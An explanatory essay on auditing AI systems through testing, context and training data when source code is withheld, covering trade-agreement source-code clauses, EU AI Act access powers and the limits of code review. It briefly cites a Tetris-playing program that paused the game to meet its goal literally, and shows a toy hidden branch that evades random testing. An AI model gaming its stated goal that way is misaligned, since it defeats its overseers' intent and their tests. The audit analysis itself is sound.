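# Auditing AI through its context of use and its training data instead of its source code

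## Why would anyone audit an AI system without its source code?

An AI audit checks an AI system against a standard, which may be a law, a technical norm or the developer's own promises. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that the check should be systematic, independent and based on evidence. They separate internal audits by a company's own staff from external audits by regulators, certification bodies, audit firms or researchers.

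An outside auditor of ordinary software might ask for its source code, the instructions that programmers write. Developers of AI systems often refuse to share theirs because they treat it as a trade secret. One proposed alternative is to test the system in the setting where people use it and examine the data it learned from. Proponents hope this gives a regulator enough evidence that the system is robust, meaning that it keeps working when inputs are unusual, changed or hostile, and that its risk controls work. Risk controls are measures meant to prevent or limit harm, such as filters, refusal rules or human reviewers.

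Regulators have reasons to ask for source code. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients doses hundreds of times higher than normal, and some of them died. Cosmina Dorobantu, Florian Ostmann and Christina Hitrova recount in a chapter of Borchert and Winters's *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade* (2021) that investigators put much of the blame on errors in the machine's source code. Volkswagen's engineers later wrote code that manipulated the results of emissions tests. An authority may want to see code before a product reaches the market (ex ante access) or after harm or a suspected breach (ex post access). Approval procedures rarely involved analyzing source code when the chapter was written, and it cites the emissions scandals as evidence that such procedures can miss problems.

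CCIA's *Rules of the Road* (2023), a paper from a trade association of technology companies, gives the developers' side. A company invests in an AI product to have something its rivals lack, and will invest less if a government can make it hand over the design. The paper cites China, where mandatory disclosure under an equipment certification scheme coincided with widespread allegations of theft, including cases involving Motorola, Cisco, Google and Tesla, but it does not trace any particular theft to the scheme. Several recent trade agreements restrict governments' power to demand code, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) asks whether the evidence justifies keeping these restrictions.

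In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the firm had reached its result, and the firm claimed trade secrecy. A Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose, among other things, the data it had processed and the formula behind the score, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law. The Court of Justice of the European Union then ruled that the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The firm might, for example, tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome, but handing over an algorithm would not be an adequate explanation by itself. If the firm believes the information contains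 trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The case concerned one person's right to an explanation, which is narrower than a safety audit, but the judges treated having the algorithm and knowing how the system treats people as separate matters.

### The parts of an AI system

A small invented example helps to show why they are separate. A bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

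score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years at current address

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 550. An applicant who earns 30,000 a year, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for four years scores 500 + 60 − 40 + 20 = 540, so the bank refuses the loan.

In a rule-based version of this system, somebody at the bank chose the numbers 500, 2, −40 and 5 and typed them into the program, so an auditor can read the scoring policy in the source code.

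In a learned version, a programmer writes training code that sets the numbers. It works through the records of, say, 100,000 old loans and adjusts the numbers until the scores separate borrowers who repaid from borrowers who did not. Those records are the training data, and the resulting numbers are the model weights. A separate program, the running code, loads the weights from a file and computes each score by multiplying and adding. Suppose the bank retrains the model on loans from another region, where a missed payment was a weaker sign of trouble. The missed-payment penalty comes out at 25 instead of 40, and the other numbers stay the same. The same applicant now scores 555 and gets the loan, although no line of code has changed.

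The code can still produce a wrong score. If the running code treats monthly income as yearly income, the applicant's 30 becomes 2.5 and the score falls to 485, however good the data is. Much of what happens to applicants is also decided outside both the code and the weights. For example, the bank may keep its cut-off of 550 in a settings file, and a loan officer may be able to overrule the score.

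| Part | In the loan scorer | What it determines | A fault that could sit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records of old loans and their outcomes | Which patterns the model can pick up | Hardly any records from one group of borrowers |
| Training code | The program that fits the numbers to the records | Which inputs count and what the fitting aims at | A target of late payment where the bank meant default |
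| Model weights | 500, 2, −40 and 5 | How far each input moves the score | Heavy reliance on years at address, a possible stand-in for age |
| Running code | The program that computes the score | How an application turns into a number | Confusion of monthly and yearly income |
| Surrounding product | Application form, cut-off, loan officers | What the bank does with the score | Officers who never overrule a bad score |

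An auditor who had a model's file could read its policy from the weights if there were only four, but not if there were 540 billion, as in Google's 2022 language model PaLM.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

Dorobantu and colleagues, in their chapter for Borchert and Winters, explain why programmers gave up on written rules for many tasks. A program that recognised dogs in photographs by rule would need instructions covering a giant schnauzer and a westie, a close-up of a face and a distant animal in poor light. Programmers found it easier to write code that extracts the relevant features from thousands of labelled pictures. This changes what an auditor can learn from reading the code. Static analysis, or studying code without running it, is enough for a few lines that check whether a user is old enough to vote. The ranking code of a search engine calls for dynamic analysis, in which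 the auditor runs the code and studies its outputs, and even then the results have limits. Dorobantu and colleagues consider it impossible to understand some highly complex learned systems completely, but they argue that an analyst understands any software, simple or complex, better with the code than without it.

The social network Twitter, now X, gave outsiders a chance to test how much source code reveals when it released the code of its recommendation algorithm in March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Learned models estimate how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to a given tweet. The system multiplies each probability by a number for how much the company values that action, then ranks tweets by the total. Twitter published the code for training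 the models but withheld the models and their data, citing users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the system to find out why it had shown someone a particular tweet. The multipliers, which Narayanan thought the most important disclosure, were not in the code either. Staff adjusted them often and stored them elsewhere, so Twitter had to publish them separately.

The code did show that the algorithm multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience, because reach also depends on how users respond to what the algorithm shows them. Narayanan also wrote that, in general, two models with different algorithms and the same training data will behave much more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data. This is an expert's generalisation about recommender systems, offered without an experiment,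 but the loan scorer behaves this way.

In the code X published in January 2026, learning had replaced still more of the written rules. According to the documentation quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". A model resembling Grok, the company's chatbot, now predicts engagement from a user's history. This time X withheld the multipliers for security reasons, along with the trained model and any information about its training data. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University said that such releases create a "pretense" of transparency, because nobody can do real auditing work with them. Both releases show how little code explains without the weights and data, but because they were voluntary and partial, they are poor evidence about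 what a regulator with full powers could learn from code.

### Kinds of audit and levels of access

The term "algorithmic audit" is "ill-defined and inexact", according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. British regulators, in the DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, apply it to anything from checking a company's paperwork to inspecting an algorithm's inner workings. Of the six inspection methods in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), only one is a code audit. The others gather evidence from outside, for instance through user surveys or "sock puppets", fake accounts that researchers create to see how a platform treats different kinds of people.

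Code-level inspection means reading or analysing source code to find faults or forbidden behaviour. In the bank, it would catch the confusion over monthly income.

A contextual audit examines a system against the risks and rules of one particular use, with the people, inputs and conditions of that use. For the loan scorer, auditors would start with the bank's applicants and the lending law it must follow. They might submit pairs of applications that differ in a single detail, leave fields blank, and check whether loan officers overrule scores. Shea Brown, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan propose a similar approach in work that *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises. They want every audit to begin by analysing the context and the interests and rights of the people affected, whereas common audits often examine only the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs.

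In a training data review, reviewers examine what data a model learned from, where it came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The bank's reviewers would check which years and regions the old loans cover and what counted as a default. They would also notice that applicants the bank had turned down have no repayment record.

What an auditor can do depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and internal computations. Many levels of access fall between these two, such as seeing the probabilities behind an answer but not the weights that produced them. Outside-the-box access, a term from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, covers information about how a developer built and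 deployed the system, including data, documents, source code and internal test results. Definitions vary between papers, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code, but typically not training data, as part of white-box access.

Under Casper and colleagues' division of access types, an auditor who never sees the code may still have a great deal to work with. A contextual audit needs at least black-box access and some knowledge of how the customer uses the product. A training data review needs outside-the-box access, and developers may guard their data as closely as their code. One reason for their reluctance, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, is that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving aside the resources needed. The same paper treats black-box access as the minimum for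 any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system being audited.

### The case for looking elsewhere

CCIA also argues that regulators can test and certify products robustly without source code. It says there is broad agreement on this, and its one citation is the face recognition testing programme of NIST, the American standards institute. It accepts that regulators and consumers should understand the basis of automated decisions, but thinks that disclosing how programmers coded a complex algorithm is unlikely to help them. CCIA opposes a general duty to disclose source code, but accepts that investigators may need some access after the fact where there is evidence of illegal activity, as in the Volkswagen affair, to find out whether somebody programmed the behaviour into the product.

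Christopher Yoo, a professor of law and of computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (2024) that a useful transparency rule would have to cover more than the algorithm. Yoo's "algorithm" includes the variables a system uses and the weight it gives them, so the criticism applies to more than source code. A system may be too complex for observers to understand even when its algorithm is disclosed. It may also exclude race or sex as an input but rely on a seemingly neutral variable that tracks them. Conversely, a developer may include a forbidden variable to correct a bias in the data, and a reader could wrongly take this as evidence of discrimination.

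Yoo therefore wants disclosure about the source, scope and quality of training data. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool after it reproduced the bias against women in the company's past hiring. Scope matters even when nobody has been unfair. AI weather models have beaten conventional forecasts, but researchers worried that extreme events are too rare in the records for the models to learn them. More data of the same kind would not solve that problem. A model can also fail because the world has changed since the developer collected the data. Some observers give this explanation for the losses of Zillow, a property website that used an algorithm to buy houses during the pandemic.

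Yoo also wants developers to disclose how they test their systems before release, because a pass means little to someone who does not know the test. Seat belts that had passed a crash test later failed when engineers moved the test weight, which changed the angle of the strain on the anchors. AI systems can also meet a goal as literally stated without doing what was intended. One program, told to play Tetris for as long as possible, paused the game. Yoo wants evaluation to continue after release because some problems emerge only when a system interacts with real users and other systems at scale.

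These arguments do not justify keeping code closed. Yoo considers disclosure of algorithms useful but insufficient, and wants the other disclosures as well, within the limits of trade secrecy, copyright, privacy and cybersecurity law. CCIA would replace routine code disclosure with testing. The proposal to audit through context and data combines a list of evidence taken largely from Yoo with CCIA's reason for omitting the code.

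Opponents fear that audits with weak access will give false reassurance, which the German Marshall Fund calls "audit-washing" in its title. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can mislead because the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. Dorobantu and colleagues expect performance tests to become less conclusive as software grows more complex. That would make code more necessary for auditing learned systems, although CCIA thinks code explains little about them. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, calls source code the starting point of a meaningful audit because it reveals what the developer intended, although auditors also need logs of how the system behaved. Kushe also objects to rules that open the code only after an investigation has begun, because a lending or diagnostic system may have affected millions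 of people by then. Auditors who consider context can still give false reassurance if they reduce that context to a score. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* contends that an algorithm can pass every fairness test and still entrench racism, because the metrics leave out the institutions in which it operates.

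## What may a regulator demand under trade agreements and AI laws?

Many recent trade agreements contain a source code clause, in which governments promise not to make one another's companies hand over source code. Suppose a Canadian firm owns the loan scorer and wants to sell it to banks in Mexico. Under the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, Mexico cannot make the firm hand over its code as a condition of selling there. But if a Mexican regulator later investigates the scorer for discrimination, it may require the code for that investigation, as long as it guards against leaks.

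The clause protects only software owned by someone from a partner country, so it does not limit what Mexico demands of Mexican firms. It also gives the Canadian firm no right to sue, because the owners of code cannot normally invoke these clauses themselves, as the Blavatnik School of Government points out. Canada would have to bring a dispute against Mexico, and the usual penalty if Mexico lost would be retaliatory tariffs.

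*Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) traces the source code clauses to complaints about forced technology transfer. Some governments, including China's, let foreign companies in only if they shared commercially valuable information. Nobody accuses the EU, Japan, Britain or the United States of this, yet they put the clause into agreements with one another because they want a "gold standard" to take into later negotiations. The Blavatnik brief, which Irion co-wrote, finds little compelling evidence that the clauses protect companies from forced disclosure, since the governments that force disclosure have not signed them. RCEP, an agreement among fifteen Asia-Pacific countries including China, has no such clause.

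Most of the clauses restrict ex ante access more than ex post access. They forbid a government to make disclosure a condition of entering or staying on the market, and their exceptions mainly allow access once an authority has opened a case. Irion concludes that a law requiring disclosure of code for certification before sale would conflict with a typical clause. The exceptions name only public bodies, such as courts and regulators, which leaves out academics, journalists and, in most versions, private audit firms.

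### How the wording differs

The table compares six versions. Irion reprints the first three, the Blavatnik brief quotes the fourth, and Kushe describes the two Indian ones. CPTPP is a trade agreement among Pacific Rim countries that Britain has since joined.

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | When an authority may still obtain code | Routine checks before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition for import, distribution, sale or use | For patent matters; there is no exception for investigations | No |
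| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code and algorithms expressed in it, on the same condition | For a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Doubtful |
| EU–UK, Article 207 | Source code, with no such condition attached | On the order of a court, a competition authority or a regulator protecting the public's safety online | Only under the general exceptions |
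| UK–Ukraine, Article 132-P | Source code and algorithms embedded in it, but not descriptions of those algorithms | For an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, including by a designated conformity assessment body | Yes, according to the Blavatnik brief |
| India–UK, Article 12.15 | Source code and algorithms embedded in it, but not descriptions of those algorithms | For investigations, inspections, enforcement actions and court cases, with a footnote on "algorithmic accountability" | Kushe sees only a route to audits after an incident |
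| India–EU, Article 9.9 | Source code, including code inside products, as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use | For investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement actions and court cases, and to protect competition | No standing power, according to Kushe |

CPTPP has the oldest text and lets regulators demand the least. Its source-code clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, so it would apply to an off-the-shelf scorer but not to one built for a single bank. A government may order the seller of an off-the-shelf product to change the code to comply with the law, but no exception lets the government read the code first. The clause might not cover a court order in a lawsuit, because such an order is arguably not a condition of sale.

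The EU–UK agreement has a wider ban on demanding source code, with different exceptions. Courts and competition authorities can obtain code. A regulator checking loan scorers for discrimination is in a weaker position, because the exception for regulators concerns the safety of users online. For certification before sale, the agreement refers to the general exceptions, which are hard to meet.

Specialists disagree about whether the newer trade agreements let regulators demand access before a case is under way. The Blavatnik brief reads the UK–Ukraine wording as allowing checks before sale as well as investigations afterwards. Kushe reads a very similar list in the India–EU agreement as allowing access only once a case has begun. The wording alone does not settle this. "Inspection" and "examination" could include routine checks, since food inspectors visit restaurants that nobody has complained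 about and bank examiners examine healthy banks. The UK–Ukraine text supports that reading more strongly because it names conformity assessment bodies, which ordinarily check products before sale. The word "specific" in the USMCA supports the narrower reading. No panel has settled the matter under the USMCA, and ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), kept by an association of trade compliance professionals, found no completed panel report on any part of the digital trade chapter.

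Kushe also argues that the India–EU text protects more than a standard clause because it lists import, export, distribution, sale and use. That is questionable, since the EU–UK ban has no list and therefore applies whatever the reason for the demand. Kushe is more persuasive about documents. The India–UK text includes a sentence that excludes an algorithm expressed in some other form from protection, so a regulator can demand a written account of how a system works. The India–EU text has no such sentence, and a company could argue that its logic is protected in any form. For an auditor who works from documents and tests, the lack of that sentence would be a bigger obstacle than the lack of access to the code.

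Neither Indian agreement deals with systems that keep changing. If the loan scorer is retrained every month, the penalty for a missed payment may be 40 in March and 25 in April, and an investigator who arrives in May to examine a March decision needs the March version. Kushe wanted India to secure a definition of the version under audit and a duty to keep logs and records of inputs and outputs. India can ask again at the agreement's five-year review.

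Even the UK–Ukraine text leaves gaps, according to the Blavatnik brief. It does not define a "designated conformity assessment body", so it is unclear whether private audit firms qualify, although the British government hopes to rely on them. It also does not provide for a trade union that wants to examine a management system before an employer installs it, or for disputes that go to mediation instead of court. These chapters usually exempt AI that governments buy for their own use, but the exemption may not cover components from suppliers further down the chain.

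### Could weights, data and interfaces count as source code?

A company might claim that the clause also protects whatever an auditor requests instead of source code. None of the agreements Irion examined defines "source code of software", so a panel would look for the ordinary meaning of the words in their context, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires. Irion starts from a dictionary definition, a program in a source language, and concludes that the term includes learning algorithms written in code, even when a machine generated the code. The Blavatnik brief goes further, saying that a panel might reasonably include training data and datasets, because computer scientists consulted for the brief said that the term has no settled definition and that people often use "code" for learned models as well.

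The case for counting training data as source code is weak, because records of old loans are not instructions that a computer runs. Weights are harder to classify, especially under the USMCA, which also protects an "algorithm expressed in that source code" and defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem. In the loan scorer, the running code expresses the steps, and the weights, stored in a separate file, are arguably only values that the steps use. A company could reply that the steps cannot solve the problem without those values.

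Industry requests suggest that it does not consider weights safely covered by Article 19.16 of the USMCA. In comments to the US Trade Representative, CCIA (2025) asked for a new annex in which the three USMCA countries would promise not to require disclosure of weights as a condition for marketing an AI application. CCIA would have little need for the annex if the article clearly covered weights, though lobbyists sometimes ask for protection they already have. BSA, which represents software companies, described the existing rule as a ban on forced disclosure of "source code, algorithms, or other trade secrets". Under that description, the rule would cover training data that is a trade secret, as it often is, but the phrase "other trade secrets" does not appear in the article. ICPA says that the article does not expressly address weights or training data.

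The most serious argument concerns application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An auditor who wants to submit 50,000 test applications to the loan scorer needs one. Irion argues that the clause shields APIs from government demands because programmers write them in source code. If so, the clause would obstruct even black-box testing. Irion also thought such a clause would be inconsistent with an EU proposal to give approved researchers access to data from large platforms, partly through APIs.

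This argument conflates two demands. A regulator who asks for an interface's code is asking for source code, but one who asks to use the interface submits an application and gets back a score without seeing any code. The clauses forbid requiring "access to" source code, which is an odd description of that exchange. Irion's concern is stronger for a law that makes companies build a standard interface or publish its technical details. Because no panel has ruled, the Blavatnik brief recommends that any future clause define source code narrowly and explicitly exclude APIs.

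### The necessity test

A government that breaks the clause can defend itself under the general exceptions, which most digital trade agreements model on Article XIV of the World Trade Organization's services agreement. That article lists acceptable aims, including public morals, public order, health and the enforcement of laws on matters such as fraud, privacy and safety. The government must show that its measure was necessary for the aim. A WTO panel weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. If the other side proposes a less restrictive alternative, the government must explain why that alternative is not reasonably available or would not protect people as well. The measure also must not discriminate arbitrarily or be a disguised restriction on trade.

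Suppose Mexico required the source code of every foreign lending system before sale. Canada could propose that Mexico instead test each system with pairs of applications and review the loan data used to train it. Mexico would then have to show that these methods miss something it has a right to catch, such as a rule that acts only on a rare combination of inputs. If it did, Canada's alternative would fail, because a government may choose how much protection it wants. Otherwise, Mexico's demand for code would probably fail. A developer who argues that audits of context and data work as well as reading code is therefore also making the legal case against demanding code.

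The trade lawyers Mitchell, Let and Tang, quoted in the Blavatnik brief, advise regulators to require source code only in exceptional situations, where a system poses a high risk to one of the listed aims. They also advise regulators to state clearly what level of protection they want, which makes it harder for an opponent to offer an alternative that delivers less. The Blavatnik brief acknowledges that the exceptions are narrow but questions whether such limited inspection is in the public interest, and favours changing the clauses instead.

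Irion adds that the defending government carries the burden of proof, and that the lack of agreed international standards for AI makes the defence riskier. A rule limited to high-risk systems has a better chance of surviving a challenge than a general one. In a letter to the US Trade Representative, seventeen Members of Congress (2025) cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which only 2 of 48 attempts to use the exceptions at the WTO succeeded. Public Citizen campaigns against these rules, and the WTO cases did not concern source code clauses, so the count is better evidence of how hard the test is to meet than of how an AI case would end.

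This test also depends on how broadly a panel interprets "source code". If the term included training data or APIs, the alternatives that Canada proposed would need an exception too. Mexico could then argue that these alternatives are hardly less restrictive than reading the code, but it would also have to justify each lighter form of audit it wanted to require.

### The dispute over the USMCA

American negotiators included the clause in their agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan, but in October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for such provisions. According to the Blavatnik brief, the government was concerned that they left less room to regulate AI and other digital technologies. New Zealand also stopped negotiating them, after a tribunal found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms and training data. Britain, the EU, Australia,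 Singapore and Japan continued to negotiate them with revised wording.

The USMCA clause stayed in place after the United States changed its position, and the agreement's six-year review gave both sides a chance to reopen it. The members of Congress asked the Trade Representative to delete the clause, Article 19.16. They argued that proposed laws would enable outside audits of AI in credit, hiring, housing and criminal justice, that such audits "generally require source code disclosure", and that the exception for specific investigations would not allow them. They also considered the clause redundant because WTO rules already protect trade secrets.

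Their first claim is too broad. Irion, who also opposes the clause, says that not all types of audit need source code, and most of the inspection methods on the Ada Lovelace Institute's list do not require it. The members also write that the agreement would "preempt" American laws. Against the United States, Article 19.16 protects only code with Mexican or Canadian owners, so Congress could require an American developer to open its code without breaching the article. A law that applied to everyone would breach the article only in its effect on Canadian and Mexican companies, and that breach would lead to a dispute between governments. The clause might still discourage legislators from requiring access to code, because they seldom write separate rules for foreign firms.

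CCIA took the opposite view. It saw no credible evidence that the rules would constrain reasonable American laws, and it wanted to avoid changes to the digital trade chapter. Its proposed annex would also commit the three countries to accept one another's conformity assessments and to share test results where no standards exist yet. A Mexican regulator would then have to accept an American body's check of an AI system, so the quality of such checks would matter more.

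Critics focused on the annex's sentence about weights. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* objected that weights can be essential for independent audits and for finding security flaws. It said CCIA wanted to bar governments from requesting information on weights as a condition for market access. CCIA's text is narrower and refers to mandatory disclosure of the weights themselves, so a regulator could still ask how a developer trained or tested them. Two Democratic lawmakers repeated the broader description in July 2026, when they urged the Trade Representative to remove the source code clause and asked whether officials had discussed it with technology executives.

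Two Washington think tanks argued for keeping the clause. CSIS's *Reinforce, Don't Reopen* recommended against renegotiating the chapter because doing so would create uncertainty. It proposed adding a side letter with common definitions of AI risk and mutual recognition of safety standards. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* called the protection of source code and algorithms one of the chapter's most important commitments and argued that the chapter should cover AI. Neither paper explained how a regulator would check a system whose code it cannot demand.

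On July 1, 2026, the United States declined to extend the USMCA for another sixteen years. The agreement remains in force until 2036 unless a member withdraws, with a review every year (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). In response, CCIA (2026) supported renewal. As of October 18, ICPA found no legal change to the digital trade chapter and no formal three-country proposal on AI source code, weights or training data. Public comments for the 2027 review are due on January 12. On December 3, EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026) reported that the U.S. Trade Representative saw a chance of an interim deal at the coming G20 summit, but for now Article 19.16 applies as written.

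### What AI laws let an authority see

Trade agreements limit what a government may demand, but a regulator also needs a domestic law that gives it the power to make demands. The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and some medical devices. Article 74 gives the national authorities that police products on the market full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires, through an API where appropriate. They can obtain the source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and when tests and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

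A European authority examining the loan scorer would start with the 100,000 old loans and the developer's documents. It might find that the scorer gives strange results for applicants who report monthly income, ask the developer for an explanation and run more tests. If it still could not establish whether the scorer complied, it could ask for the code. An authority that follows this order can argue that its request meets the necessity test, because it has already tried the less restrictive alternatives.

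Trade commitments helped produce this arrangement. The Blavatnik brief reports that the EU reduced its ambitions on source code while drafting the Act, to keep it consistent with EU trade agreements. This is a counterexample to the claim that the clauses never constrain reasonable laws, although CCIA made that claim only about American laws.

Under Annex VII of the Act, outside certification bodies that check a system before sale get full access to its training data. If all other reasonable means of verifying the system have proved insufficient, they may also examine the trained model, including its parameters (weights). The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have given them the source code at that stage instead. Annex VII applies mainly to biometric systems such as face recognition. The developer of a credit scorer carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to see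 the training data before the scorer goes on sale.

Authorities will not use these powers fully for some time. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as lending and hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

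Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, when the developer has supplied insufficient information in response to a request, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. It may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This power has applied since August 2, 2026. The article does not require the Commission to exhaust every test before requesting code, so the Commission can request a chatbot model's code more easily than a national authority can request a credit scorer's.

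American law relies more on the states. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028. An independent auditor may not count as a "regulatory body" under the USMCA. That could matter if the auditor wanted a Canadian developer's code, but the clause does not protect American developers from their own country's laws.

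In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. Public Citizen warns that it threatens dozens of state laws through lawsuits by a Justice Department task force. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides the states. Federal AI rules are virtually nonexistent, according to Public Citizen, so a successful challenge to a state's audit requirement would leave no federal requirement in its place.

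### Public summaries of training data

Some laws also make developers tell the public about their training data. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The developer must describe the public, licensed, scraped, user-provided and synthetic data it used. For scraped data, it must name the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of content taken, though the requirement is lower for small companies. It does not have to list individual works.

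California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning of the data, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. A regulator that asks for information about training data instead of source code can therefore still face trade-secret objections.

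*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes three "disclosure fallacies" and finds a gap at each stage of such policies. The first is a specification gap, where the required information does not serve the policy's stated goal. For example, a summary of the loan scorer's data might accurately report that it covers 100,000 loans over eight years and includes personal information, but not tell an applicant that it contains very few borrowers from one group. The second gap is between what the law requires and what is enforced. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, and an outsider who sees only the summary cannot check it against the data. The third gap is in impact, because even an accurate summary may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

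## What does reading the source code show about an AI system?

Under the AI Act, a national authority can ask for a high-risk system's source code only after it has tried and failed to answer a question with tests, data and documents. Whether it makes sense to leave the code until last depends on what the authority would learn from it.

### Reading code and running it

Besides reading a program's code (static analysis), analysts can run the program (dynamic analysis). Kroll, Huey and colleagues explain in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that analysts can either watch it in ordinary use or, more powerfully, feed it inputs they choose.

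Suppose a dishonest programmer at the bank wants to get a friend a loan. The running code of the loan scorer might then contain these lines:

```
score = 500 + 2 * income - 40 * missed + 5 * years
if income == 31 and missed == 2 and years == 17:
    score = 900
```

Anyone who reads the code will ask about the second line. A tester who cannot read it will discover what that line does only by happening to try the friend's application. If income runs from 1 to 200 thousand, missed payments from 0 to 20 and years at the address from 0 to 50, there are 200 × 21 × 51 = 214,200 possible applications. Trying 50,000 of them at random gives a 23 percent chance of including the friend's. If the form records exact incomes up to 200,000, there are about 214 million possibilities and the chance falls to 0.02 percent. Kroll and colleagues point out more generally that no amount of testing can make an observer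 certain about an untested input.

Dorobantu and colleagues, in Borchert and Winters, describe how Ronald Harris, a software engineer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, tampered with more than 30 slot machines in the 1990s. He added code that triggered a jackpot when a player inserted coins in a particular order. An inspector who only played the machines would have been very unlikely to find that order.

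Reading the code also makes testing more efficient. If an analyst can see that the scorer uses the same formula for every application except at one branch, a few ordinary applications and one that takes the branch will cover everything. When two similar applicants get very different results, the code helps explain why. Without it, a tester cannot easily tell whether a programmer wrote a special case, the applicants fell on either side of a reasonable boundary, or the rule is too sensitive to small differences.

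Readers of code miss things as well. Heartbleed, a flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in open-source software. It went unnoticed for two years although anyone could read the code, and the best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it because its structure was slightly unusual. Unauthorized code went undetected for years in Juniper security devices, despite expert review. Programmers hold an annual contest to write code that looks harmless but, for example, miscounts votes. An analyst must also know the environment the code runs in, because a program may behave differently at another time of day or with a new version of shared software.

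Kroll and colleagues wrote before language models could review code. Automated tools of the time were best at finding errors that make a program crash or misuse memory. A logic bug breaks an unstated rule about how the program should work, often without any visible failure. The bank's confusion of monthly and yearly income is one example, since the program runs normally but prints a wrong score. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. These methods should help regulators with few engineers, although any reviewer still has to work out what the program was supposed to do.

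### What no program can decide about other programs

Better tools will not remove every limit. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a lending program would ever refuse an applicant for being over 60. Someone could then take any other program, P, and write a lending program that runs P first and refuses everyone over 60 only if P finishes. The checker's result for that lending program would show whether P finishes or runs forever. No program can determine this for every P, so no such checker can exist.

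Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the procedure would be wrong about that program. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. Any automatic checker for such a property must fail on some programs.

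Kroll and colleagues present the theorem as a limit on all testing, whether the checker only reads the program or also runs it, so it is no reason to prefer running a program to reading its code. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. Without the hidden branch, simple arithmetic proves that each extra missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 40 points. Engineers can also write software so that such proofs are possible, as the aviation industry does to ensure that guidance software does not crash. Kroll and colleagues want developers to design for oversight from the start, because an analyst who arrives later may find a program that nobody can fully check.

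The theorem matters less for a trained model than one might expect. A model that performs a fixed amount of arithmetic always finishes, so an analyst could in principle try every possible input. In practice, there are far too many inputs to try and too many weights to understand.

### Therac-25 and Toyota

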